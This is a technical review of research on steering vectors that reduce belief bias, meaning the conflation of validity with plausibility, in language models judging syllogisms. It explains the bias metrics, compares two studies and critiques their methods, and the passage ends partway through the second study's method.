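# Debiasing steering vectors and their effect on reasoning accuracy in language models

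## Validity, plausibility and how the bias is measured

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change its output without retraining it. A debiasing vector is a steering vector meant to weaken the influence of one concept on judgements about another. Since 2025, several groups have tried such vectors on the content effect, the tendency of language models to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable and invalid when its conclusion is absurd. Logical validity does not depend on whether the conclusion is believable. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) use quite different methods to build their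 vectors, and both report less bias and, in many cases, higher accuracy. The value of these results depends on what "less bias" means, and the two papers measure it differently.

### Syllogisms and the four combinations

The main experiments use syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which together relate three terms. Each statement has one of four forms: all X are Y, no X are Y, some X are Y, or some X are not Y. The middle term appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. In "all labradors are dogs, all dogs are canines, so all labradors are canines", the middle term is "dogs".

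An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its form alone, so that no choice of words can make the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for. Two premises can combine in 64 ways, and Bertolazzi and colleagues count 27 that yield a valid conclusion of some kind. Their count assumes that every term applies to at least one thing. Without that assumption, "all unicorns are horses" and "all unicorns have horns" would not establish that some horses have horns, since there may be no unicorns.

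In these studies, a conclusion is plausible if it is true in the actual world. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility could be a matter of degree, but they treat it as yes or no. This gives four combinations of validity and plausibility, which their examples illustrate.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
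| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

Both valid arguments have the same form (all A are B, all A are C, so some C are B), so anyone judging by form must give them the same verdict, even though the one about cats sounds silly. Of the two invalid arguments, the one with the true conclusion is easier to mistake for valid. Its premises establish only that dogs and canines are not cats, which leaves open how dogs and canines relate to each other. Replacing "canines" with "parrots" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. The other argument is invalid because the labradors that are not canines need not include every dog, so some dogs could still be canines under its premises.

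Judging by plausibility gives the right answer in two of the four combinations. It gives the wrong answer in the other two, the conflict items, which are valid arguments with a false conclusion and invalid arguments with a true one. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) give an example of an invalid argument with a true conclusion: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The argument is invalid because the same reasoning would make cows flowers, since they also need water.

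The conflict items are asymmetrical, though. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, because true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. So a valid but implausible item always requires the reasoner to assume something false, such as that all canines are cats, and reason from it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that this requirement is the source of the models' difficulty. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so the training data contains few valid arguments with false ones, and a model may learn to treat validity and the truth of the premises as the same property. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

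### Belief bias in people and in language models

People show the same weakness, and psychologists were studying it long before language models existed. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic short prose passages containing two premises and asked whether a given conclusion followed. By swapping two terms, they could make a believable conclusion unbelievable without changing the argument's logical form. For example, if no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives an equally valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive.

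When the conclusion was believable, 92% of students accepted the valid argument and 92% accepted the invalid one. When it was unbelievable, 46% accepted the valid argument and 8% accepted the invalid one. Nearly all the students therefore accepted a believable conclusion whether or not it followed from the premises. They answered correctly 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

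Evans and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. In a second experiment, with 64 students, one group saw the premises without the surrounding prose. In a third, with 32, the instructions stressed that a conclusion must follow only from the given information. The bias shrank but stayed large. In the two experiments, 66% and 67% accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 13% and 6% when the conclusion was unbelievable. Belief made less difference on valid arguments (86% against 62%, and 91% against 53%). Later psychologists treated this asymmetry as part of the phenomenon, and *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* credits the 1983 experiments with establishing it. Evans and colleagues considered several explanations. People may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Or they may feel free to follow their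 beliefs when the premises neither prove nor contradict the conclusion.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; journal version 2024), by Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, first reported the effect in language models. The researchers gave models and people three kinds of problem: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging syllogisms, and the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Models, like people, answered more accurately when the content supported the logical inference. This finding about behaviour left open what happens inside the model, which is the question the work on steering starts from.

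### Activations, and how to add a vector to them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, and the next layer computes new lists from these. All the lists in a given model have the same length, so researchers can treat activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions and average or subtract them entry by entry. They often look at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its next word, here "valid" or "invalid", at that position.

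The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is the difference in means. Collect the activations at some layer for many inputs, sort them into two groups, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the positive group (for example, arguments that the model calls valid) and μ₋ is that of the negative group (arguments that it calls invalid). If activations had only two entries and these averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v would be (2, −1), which points from the average "invalid" case to the average "valid" one. When Bertolazzi and colleagues compute a validity vector, they sort the arguments by the model's own answers rather than by the correct answers, because they want to know what the model treats as valid, including its mistakes.

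To steer, one adds the vector to the activation of a new input while the model is running:

h′ = h + α·v

The original activation is h, the altered one is h′, and the number α sets the strength. With α = 1.5 and the toy vector above, the activation (2, 1) becomes (5, −0.5), and all later layers compute from the new numbers. If α is zero nothing happens. A negative α pushes the other way. The model's weights stay as they were, so that leaving out the addition restores the original model at once. Valentino and colleagues tried values of α from −3 to 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried values from 1 to 3 for their debiasing vector and settled on 1.5. (In some later methods α is the share of a target activation that the researchers mix into the original, which makes it a number between 0 and 1.)

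A vector that steers from "invalid" to "valid" makes the model answer "valid" more often for both valid and invalid arguments, so it does not reduce the bias. Reducing the bias requires a different contrast, and the methods differ mainly in which contrast they use. Bertolazzi and colleagues compare activations from judging validity with activations from judging plausibility, while Valentino and colleagues compare activations that led to correct answers with activations that led to wrong ones. All of these methods face the same difficulty: the directions for validity and plausibility lie close together inside these models, so steering along one partly steers along the other.

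### Three measures of one bias

All the measures in use start from the same four numbers, the accuracies on the four combinations. Write VP for accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions, VI for valid and implausible, IP for invalid and plausible, II for invalid and implausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues report the following for Qwen2.5-32B in the zero-shot setting, where the model has to answer at once, with no worked examples and no written reasoning:

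VP = 100, VI = 60.92, IP = 67.5, II = 98.04

The plain average accuracy is 81.62%. The model is nearly perfect when plausibility matches validity, but it errs on more than a third of the items where the two conflict.

Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect, CE, as the average of two gaps. One is the advantage that a plausible conclusion gives on valid arguments, the other the advantage that an implausible conclusion gives on invalid ones:

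CE = ½ [(VP − VI) + (II − IP)]

For Qwen2.5-32B the gaps are 39.08 and 30.54 points, so CE is 34.81 points, or 0.348 on the paper's scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer, and 0 is supposed to mean that it plays no part.

The same formula gives a score of 0.65 for the first group of Plymouth students, who were considerably more biased than the model. The materials differ too much to interpret the exact figure. For the students, belief made a difference of 46 points on valid arguments and 84 on invalid ones, whereas in the model it made a larger difference on valid arguments. The same is true of all ten models for which Bertolazzi and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies, though in Qwen3-32B the two gaps differ by only a hundredth of a point. In the small Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps are 71 points on valid arguments and 12 on invalid ones. Like the students,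 these models favor believable conclusions, but their characteristic mistake is to reject valid arguments whose conclusions are unbelievable.

Valentino and colleagues also speak of a content effect, but they calculate something else. They describe it in words, and Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, write it out. It too is an average of two parts. The cross-plausibility gap is the difference in accuracy between all plausible and all implausible arguments. The intra-plausibility gap is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, averaged over the plausible and the implausible ones. With groups of equal size:

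cross = | (VP + IP)/2 − (VI + II)/2 |

intra = ½ ( |VP − IP| + |II − VI| )

content effect = ½ (cross + intra)

For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy is 83.75% on plausible arguments and 79.48% on implausible ones, a cross gap of 4.27 points. The intra gap is the average of 32.5 and 37.12, or 34.81 points. The average of the cross and intra gaps is about 19.5 points.

The intra gap and CE are both 34.81 because they add and subtract the same four accuracies, paired differently. They agree whenever the model favours plausible arguments in the usual way. The cross gap lowers the average. A model that relies on plausibility accepts invalid plausible arguments and rejects valid implausible ones, and these mistakes largely cancel when the cross gap compares total accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments. The same answers therefore give a content effect of 34.8 points by CE and 19.5 by the average of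 the two gaps.

The cross gap detects a failing that CE can miss. If a model scores 20 points higher on plausible content than on implausible content, whether or not the argument is valid (VP = 100, IP = 80, VI = 80, II = 60), the two halves of CE are +20 and −20. CE is therefore zero, even though content affects how well the model reasons.

Bias-penalised accuracy, the third measure, comes from Maraia and colleagues' work on abstract activation spaces, and it folds accuracy and bias into one figure. One takes the accuracy on consistent items (VP and II), subtracts the accuracy on conflict items (VI and IP), and drops the sign. This belief gap then scales down the overall accuracy:

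bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − belief gap)

Qwen2.5-32B scores 99.02 on consistent items and 64.21 on conflict items, so the gap is again 34.81 points. Multiplying the average of the two scores, 81.62, by 1 − 0.348 gives about 53. A higher number is better on this measure, unlike on the other two.

### A model that always answers "valid"

A model that ignores the argument and always answers "valid" gets every valid argument right and every invalid one wrong (VP = 100, VI = 100, IP = 0, II = 0). Its accuracy averaged over the four groups is 50%. Counted item by item on the dataset of Bertolazzi and colleagues, it would be about 42%, the share of their syllogisms that are valid. Plausibility makes no difference to the model's answers, so both gaps in CE are zero and CE is zero, the score of a perfectly unbiased model, even though the model does no reasoning.

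Valentino's formula gives a very different result. The cross gap is zero, but the intra gap is 100, because within each level of plausibility the model gets all the valid arguments right and all the invalid ones wrong. The content effect is therefore 50 points. This score is useful for detecting bias, but it does not distinguish one bias from another. A model that answers purely by plausibility, "valid" for every true conclusion and "invalid" for every false one, also has a cross gap of zero and an intra gap of 100, so it gets the same score.

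SemEval, a series of shared evaluation tasks in language processing, ran a competition on this bias in 2026. It kept the names of both gaps but changed how the cross-plausibility gap is calculated. The new version compares plausible with implausible arguments separately among the valid and the invalid ones, then averages the two differences. If the differences are taken as absolute values, this change distinguishes the two cases.

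| | Accuracy | CE (Bertolazzi) | Content effect (Valentino) | Content effect (SemEval) | Bias-penalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-shot | 81.6 | 0.348 | 19.5 | 34.8 | 53.2 |
| Always "valid" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| By plausibility alone | 50 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

The average that Valentino and colleagues describe cannot exceed 50 points if the four groups are equal in size. Yet they report 65.12 for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, when its prompt included worked examples. Either their groups were uneven or their calculation differed from their description, which is another reason not to compare their figures with those from other papers.

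Qwen2.5-32B answers more than 80% of questions correctly, but its bias-penalised accuracy is barely three points higher than that of a model whose answers don't depend on the question. We can therefore learn little from a middling score, but more from a high one, because the score cannot exceed the model's accuracy. A model that scores 95 has answered at least 95% of the items correctly, which it could not do on a balanced test by always giving the same answer.

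Valentino and colleagues deal with constant answers by dividing accuracy by content effect, which gives 1 for the model that always answers "valid" and about 4.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. The trouble is at the other end of the scale. At an accuracy of 90%, a fall in the content effect from 2 points to 1 doubles the ratio from 45 to 90, and a further half point doubles it again, although a handful of changed answers could account for either step. Maraia and colleagues plotted this runaway growth in their study across languages and kept the ratio as their main summary all the same. SemEval's web page also announced a ranking by the plain ratio. The final combined score, as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives it, is gentler:

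score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

When the content effect (CE) is expressed in percentage points, reducing it from 2 to 1 raises the score from about 43 to 53, and a model with no content effect gets a score equal to its accuracy, 90.

The zero in the second row of the table is hard to interpret in steering experiments, because a vector can push CE towards zero either by making a model favour one constant answer or by really separating validity from plausibility. Accuracy helps to tell these apart, but average accuracy can hold steady while a model gains on valid arguments and loses as much on invalid ones. The four group accuracies are less ambiguous, and readers can use them to recompute every measure above. If a model has merely started to answer "valid" more often, its accuracy will rise on both kinds of valid argument and fall on both kinds of invalid one.

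## A vector from the difference between two tasks

Bertolazzi and colleagues released the first version of their study in October 2025 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They wanted to explain the content effect before correcting it. Their explanation is that models represent validity and plausibility along similar directions, so a believable conclusion pushes the activation towards "valid". They then built the debiasing vector, and they regard its success as further evidence for this explanation. But the vector is less related to the directions they found than one might expect, so the explanation and the correction need to be examined separately.

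### Two judgements about the same statements

The researchers started from a dataset that Bertolazzi built with other colleagues in 2024. It uses ten triples of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, or pines, evergreens and trees. Each triple appears in all 64 combinations of premises, once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one, which makes 1,280 arguments. The researchers set aside 384 of these (30%) for testing.

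The models performed two tasks. In the validity task, a model judges whether an argument is valid. In the plausibility task, it sees only the conclusion of an argument from the dataset, such as "all evergreens are pines", and replies "true" or "false" depending on whether the conclusion is true in the real world.

The ten open-weight models have 4 to 32 billion parameters and come from three families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and Google's Gemma 3. All ten were biased in the zero-shot setting, though to very different degrees. The table gives their accuracy on the four combinations of validity and plausibility, the average of the four, and the content effect (CE).

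| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Accuracy | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 75.7 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0 | 32.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 0.361 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 81.6 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7 | 70.1 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 86.0 | 0.218 |
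| Qwen3-14B | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 86.5 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 0.063 |
| Gemma3-4B | 100.0 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.213 |
| Gemma3-12B | 100.0 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 0.129 |
| Gemma3-27B | 98.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 87.3 | 0.182 |

The three Qwen2.5 models are by far the most biased. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Qwen2.5-32B is far more biased than Qwen3-4B, which has an eighth of its parameters. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B.

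For every layer, the researchers computed two vectors from the model's mean activations at the last token. The validity vector is the mean for "valid" answers minus the mean for "invalid" ones, and the plausibility vector is the mean for "true" answers minus the mean for "false" ones. To test whether a vector controls the answer, they steered the model away from its original answer, adding the validity vector when it had answered "invalid" and subtracting it when it had answered "valid". They call the share of answers that flip the vector's steering power. Almost no answers flipped in the early layers, but nearly all did in some late layers, for both concepts.

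The flips are less surprising than they sound, because the validity vector is the full difference between the two averages, so adding it to the average "invalid" activation produces the average "valid" one. The flips show that the later layers use this direction when they produce the answer, but not that the direction tracks real validity, since a flip counts equally whether the new answer is right or wrong.

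### How close the two directions are

The usual measure of how closely two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine close to 0.

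Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the cosine between the validity and plausibility vectors over the layers where both had a steering power above 0.75. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 for the two main models, with and without chain of thought. The two tasks have similar prompts, share vocabulary and require a choice between two words, and any of these similarities might make the vectors alike. The researchers therefore also computed vectors for judging whether a request is harmful or harmless and whether one term is broader or narrower than another, the latter with words from the same ten triples. The cosines between these vectors and the validity vector lay between −0.17 and 0.13.

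The comparison makes it unlikely that shared words or the two-way format explain the similarity, but a general direction for approval could still explain it. "Valid" and "true" both express approval of what the model has just read, whereas "broader" does not, and a model prepares its next word in its late layers. Testing a task in which the model judges text on other grounds, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, would show how much of the similarity comes from a general approval direction.

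A cosine of 0.6 also leaves the two concepts partly distinct. A validity vector with that cosine has one part along the plausibility direction, with 0.6 of its length, and a perpendicular part with 0.8 of its length, so these models have some means of telling validity from plausibility.

The researchers then used the plausibility vector to steer judgements of validity, and the validity vector to steer judgements of plausibility. In some late layers of both main models, each vector flipped a large share of the other task's answers. Qwen3-14B, the less biased of the two, had fewer such layers. In nine of the ten models tested, the swapped vectors flipped more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where they flipped about half.

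Swapping the vectors confirms that their overlap affects the models' answers, but otherwise adds little to the cosines, from which a simple model predicts the result. Suppose the two vectors are equally long and the model changes its answer halfway between the average "invalid" activation and the average "valid" one. A plausibility vector whose cosine with the validity vector is 0.6 then moves the average "invalid" activation 60% of the way along the validity vector, which is enough to flip the answer.

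The researchers also pushed the activation by the full difference between statements that the model calls true and statements that it calls false. A believable conclusion may not produce such a push in an ordinary run of the validity task, where nobody asks the model whether the conclusion is true. The experiment therefore leaves open whether believable conclusions change the verdict in this way.

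### Does the similarity cause the bias?

If the overlap between the directions causes the content effect, models with more overlap should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression. They ran each of the ten models with and without chain of thought and with three wordings of each prompt, which gives 60 combinations. They dropped three in which small models mostly answered at once although the prompt told them to reason step by step. The fitted equation for the remaining 57 is

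CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (if zero-shot)

plus a small adjustment for each model. At a similarity of 0.6 it predicts a content effect of about 0.26 in the zero-shot setting and 0.07 with chain of thought. The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01.

The 57 observations are also not all independent. Results from the same model on three wordings of one prompt are related, and the ten models belong to only three families. The Qwen2.5 models have by far the largest zero-shot content effects. If the two directions also happen to be closer together in these models, a difference between one family and the other two could account for much of the slope.

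Another problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that the groups differ in how often their conclusions are plausible. The researchers sorted arguments by the model's own answers, and a biased model says "valid" more often when the conclusion is plausible. The test accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B imply that it called 169 of the 384 arguments valid, and 114 of those (67%) had a plausible conclusion. Of the 215 it called invalid, only 81 (38%) had one.

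The average "valid" activation therefore differs from the average "invalid" one in two respects: the model's verdict and the proportion of plausible conclusions. Let c be the average change that a plausible conclusion makes to the activation, and d the change that goes with the verdict alone. Then, roughly,

validity vector = d + 0.3 c

because the two proportions differ by about 0.3. If c resembles the plausibility vector, the bias will make the validity vector look more like the plausibility vector, even in a model where d has nothing to do with plausibility. The similarity would then be partly a result of the bias and not its cause.

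The chain-of-thought results suggest that this is not the main source of the similarity. When Qwen2.5-32B writes out its reasoning, most of its bias disappears, and so does most of the imbalance. The conclusion is plausible in 53% of the arguments it calls valid and 49% of those it calls invalid. The term in c almost vanishes, so the similarity should fall if this term produced it. Across the ten models, however, the researchers found no significant difference in similarity between the two ways of prompting (p = 0.625). A test on so few models could miss a modest drop, but most of the similarity probably does not come from the sorting.

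The regression is more exposed to the problem because it compares models that received the same kind of prompt. Among zero-shot models, a more biased one has a larger imbalance between its groups, which adds more of c to its validity vector and can raise the cosine. This could produce a positive slope even if overlap between the directions had no influence on behaviour. Averaging two validity vectors, one computed from arguments with plausible conclusions and one from arguments with implausible conclusions, would fix this, because the proportions would be equal and c would cancel out.

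The same chain-of-thought results pose a problem for the researchers' explanation. If the directions stay as close as before while the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B falls from 0.348 to about 0.1, closeness alone cannot produce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained this, and suggest tracing how the two representations develop while the model writes its reasoning.

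Their plots of the activations suggest one possible answer. In the zero-shot setting, many arguments lie near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". After written reasoning, they form tight groups far from it. A slight push from plausibility could therefore change the model's judgment of a borderline argument but not of a clear one, even though the directions are the same. On this account, the overlap determines which way plausibility pushes, but the push matters only when the model is uncertain about the logic.

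It is still unclear why the directions overlap. The researchers conjecture that they do because training texts contain few valid arguments with false premises. If so, a model that has seen many such arguments in training should have less similar vectors. The ten models cannot be used to test this, because neither Alibaba nor Google has published the training data for its models.

### Building the debiasing vector

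The debiasing vector uses neither the validity vector nor the plausibility vector. To build it, the researchers chose a layer and averaged the last-token activations over all the prompts of the validity task, whatever the answer. They called this average μ_V. They did the same for the plausibility task to get μ_P, and subtracted:

μ_V−P = μ_V − μ_P

This is the task-difference vector. During the validity task they multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the model's activation at the same layer:

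h′ = h + 1.5 (μ_V − μ_P)

The method applies the same vector to every argument. A practical advantage is that building the vector requires prompts for the two tasks but no labels showing which arguments are valid or which conclusions are true. Those labels are needed only to choose the layer and the strength.

Bertolazzi and colleagues expect the vector to isolate what is specific to validity and to move the activation away from directions sensitive to plausibility. This follows less directly from their findings about the two directions than they claim.

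In the plot of layer 50 of Qwen2.5-32B, the activations form four clusters, "valid", "invalid", "true" and "false". The validity vector joins "valid" and "invalid", the plausibility vector joins "true" and "false", and the two vectors are roughly parallel. The task-difference vector joins the midpoint of the first pair to the midpoint of the second. Averaging over all the answers in a task largely cancels the difference between "true" and "false" that defines the plausibility vector. The task-difference vector could therefore lie at any angle to the other two, and we can't use the fact that they are parallel to predict what will happen when the model's activation moves along it.

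The activations for validity prompts already average μ_V, so adding 1.5 times the task difference makes their average 2.5 times as far from μ_P as before. Steering therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the validity prompts from the plausibility prompts.

Nor does the addition erase information about plausibility. Two arguments with activations h₁ and h₂ receive the same shift, so the difference between them stays the same:

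h₁′ − h₂′ = h₁ − h₂

Steering preserves any difference between the layer 43 activations for a plausible and an implausible conclusion. Any reduction in bias must therefore come from how later layers respond to the shifted activations. Those layers may use the information about plausibility less, or the shift may change how likely the model is to give one of the two answers.

### Different results in the two main models

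The vector greatly reduced the content effect (CE) in both main models. The researchers added it at layer 43 in Qwen2.5-32B and at layer 26 in Qwen3-14B. They report accuracy and CE. Accuracy is the average of the scores on consistent items (where validity and plausibility agree) and conflict items, and CE is the consistent score minus the conflict score. Adding half of CE to accuracy therefore gives the score on consistent items, and subtracting half gives the score on conflict items. This assumes that the researchers gave the four groups equal weight after steering, as they did before it.

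| | Accuracy | CE | Consistent items | Conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, unsteered | 81.62 | 0.348 | 99.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, steered | 82.21 | 0.072 | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, unsteered | 86.54 | 0.213 | 97.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, steered | 96.70 | 0.043 | 98.9 | 94.6 |

Qwen2.5-32B gained about 14 points on conflict items and lost about 13 on consistent ones. Nearly half of the fall in its content effect therefore came from new mistakes on consistent items, which it had almost always judged correctly before. With the vector, the model misjudged at least 20 test arguments that it had judged correctly without it.

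The overall gain of 0.59 points amounts to two or three answers in a test set of 384. Rewording the prompt has a larger effect, since the unsteered model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three wordings. For this model, the results support the claim that the vector reduced bias at about the same accuracy, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that the debiasing vectors improve reasoning accuracy.

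Qwen3-14B improved on both conflict and consistent items. Before steering, it made 50 mistakes on the test set, 34 of them on valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Its accuracy of 96.70% after steering would mean about a dozen mistakes. This is the study's best evidence that a single fixed vector can help a model reason more accurately, because a model cannot reach 94.6% on conflict items and 98.9% on consistent ones by favouring one answer.

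The steered accuracy of 96.70 is questionable, however, because the main results table gives the same number for Qwen3-14B with chain of thought. There it matches the average of the four group accuracies printed above it, but a table in the appendix gives 98.47 for the same model and method. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two tables agree to within a few hundredths of a point. The paper explains neither the repeated number nor the discrepancy. It reports only accuracy and content effect after steering, so readers cannot recompute the steered figure from the four groups. The exact size of the result therefore needs confirmation.

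Bertolazzi and colleagues plot the results for the other eight models by layer but don't give them in a table. They write that the vector can reduce the content effect in all three families without sacrificing overall performance, and that "in many cases" accuracy also improves, which implies that in some cases it does not. Qwen3-32B had little room for improvement, since its content effect was only 0.063 before steering.

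### How the researchers chose the layer and the strength

The vector's effect depends on the layer where one adds it, and the researchers chose the layer by its results. A layer qualified if steering there reduced the content effect and left accuracy at most 5% below the unsteered level. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy could therefore have dropped to about 77% at a qualifying layer. The researchers picked the qualifying layer that best satisfied both aims, but gave no formula for weighing the two. They tuned the steering strength on the two main models and used the same value for the other eight.

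The paper describes training and test sets but no separate validation set. If the researchers compared layers on the test arguments, the published figures for Qwen2.5-32B are the best from about sixty layers and five strengths. The chosen layer and strength would probably do somewhat worse on new arguments, because they were selected partly for how well they suited these particular ones.

Selection alone cannot explain the drop in CE for Qwen2.5-32B. Steering lowered CE by 0.276, about eight times the unsteered model's standard error, which is about 0.035 by a rough calculation from the group accuracies. The vector therefore clearly changed how the model answers. The two chosen layers are also at similar depths, about two thirds of the way through each model (layer 43 of 64 and layer 26 of 40), which would be a coincidence if chance had picked them. But the accuracy gain of 0.59 points in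 Qwen2.5-32B is small enough for chance or selection to have produced it.

The steering strength of 1.5 raises the same concern for the two main models, because the researchers tuned it on those models. The other eight models are a fairer test of whether 1.5 works well in general, though the researchers still picked a separate layer for each.

### What else the vector contains

The two tasks differ in more than the property the model judges. A validity prompt contains two premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A plausibility prompt contains a single statement, and the model must decide whether it is true in the real world. Each prompt ends with the answer options, which are "valid" or "invalid" for validity and "true" or "false" for plausibility. Subtracting the averages captures all of these differences, and the question and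 the expected answer words are likely to have a strong influence at the last token.

The vector may therefore work by strengthening the instruction. Adding the difference between "does this follow?" and "is this true?" could have much the same effect as telling the model more forcefully to judge only whether the conclusion follows. The Plymouth students were likewise less biased when the instructions stressed that the conclusion had to follow from the given information alone. The vector would still be useful in that case, but it would be weaker evidence that the researchers had separated two entangled concepts, and a more emphatic prompt might be a simpler alternative. The three wordings in the study do not test this, since they are paraphrases with roughly equal emphasis. The zero-shot content effect of Qwen2.5-32B stayed near 0.34 across them.

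The paper describes no comparison with a random vector of the same length, so any large disturbance might have had the same effect. A disturbance that only scrambled the answers would pull accuracy in every group towards 50%, but accuracy on conflict items rose from 64% to 79% in one model and from 76% to 95% in the other, which is partial evidence against this explanation. A random vector could still happen to favour one of the two answers and so change the content effect without improving the model's logic. Repeating the experiment with many random vectors, and choosing the best layer for each by the same rule, would show how far random vectors can lower the content effect.

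Giving both tasks the same answer words would remove another difference. The model could reply "yes" or "no" to both "does the conclusion follow?" and "is the statement true?". If the resulting vector reduced the bias equally well, the original answer words would not be responsible for the reduction.

The researchers could also run a more specific test using the prompts about harmful and harmless requests that they already gave the models. Subtracting the average activation for those prompts from μ_V would give a vector that also points from another task towards the validity task, but has no special connection with plausibility. If this vector reduced the content effect as much as the original one, the benefit would come from pushing the model further into the validity task in general. If only the vector built from the plausibility task reduced the effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues would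 have much better grounds for saying that it separates validity from plausibility.

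## A vector from correct and incorrect answers

Valentino and colleagues released their study in May 2025, five months before Bertolazzi and colleagues released theirs, and presented it at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026. Their vector comes from the validity task alone and points from the activations behind a model's wrong answers to the activations behind its right ones. In several cases the researchers got the best results by subtracting the vector, even though adding it should make right answers more likely. In two models, the vector brought no benefit until they let its direction depend on the argument.

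### The syllogisms and the choice of layer

The researchers generated about 16,000 English syllogisms from 24 logical schemes (their appendix lists 27). They filled the schemes with nouns from WordNet, a lexical database that groups concepts under broader ones, such as apples under edible fruits. This gave them a much larger vocabulary than the ten triples Bertolazzi and colleagues used. The researchers set aside 2,400 arguments for building the vectors and another 2,400 for testing, with equal numbers of all four combinations of validity and plausibility.

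| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. So all apples are fruits. | All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. So some apples are institutions. |
| Invalid | All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. So all edible fruits are fruits. | All apples are institutions. All vegetations are institutions. So all apples are vegetations. |

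In these examples, the premises and conclusion are either all true or all false, so a model can often detect an absurd argument from its first sentence. The training and test sets also use the same argument schemes, so the test measures whether a vector works on new words but not whether it works on new schemes.

To decide where to steer, the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained probes, which here are single-layer linear classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations. One set predicted whether an argument was valid, and another whether it was plausible. Across the models, both kinds of probe worked best around the third quarter of the layers, mainly in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. The researchers therefore steered there, at the last token of the prompt. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried out layers and chose ones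 in the same region, about two thirds of the way through their models.

The probes show that these layers contain information about validity, but the model might not use it. The location also doesn't help separate validity from plausibility, since information about plausibility peaks in the same layers.

### How the vector is built

Valentino and colleagues use a method called contrastive activation addition. They run the model on the training arguments, compare its answers with the correct ones and sort the activations accordingly. Those that led to a correct verdict form the positive group, and those that led to a wrong one form the negative group. With N pairs of activations, one from each group, the vector is

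v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

This is another difference in means, which the researchers multiply by α and add as before.

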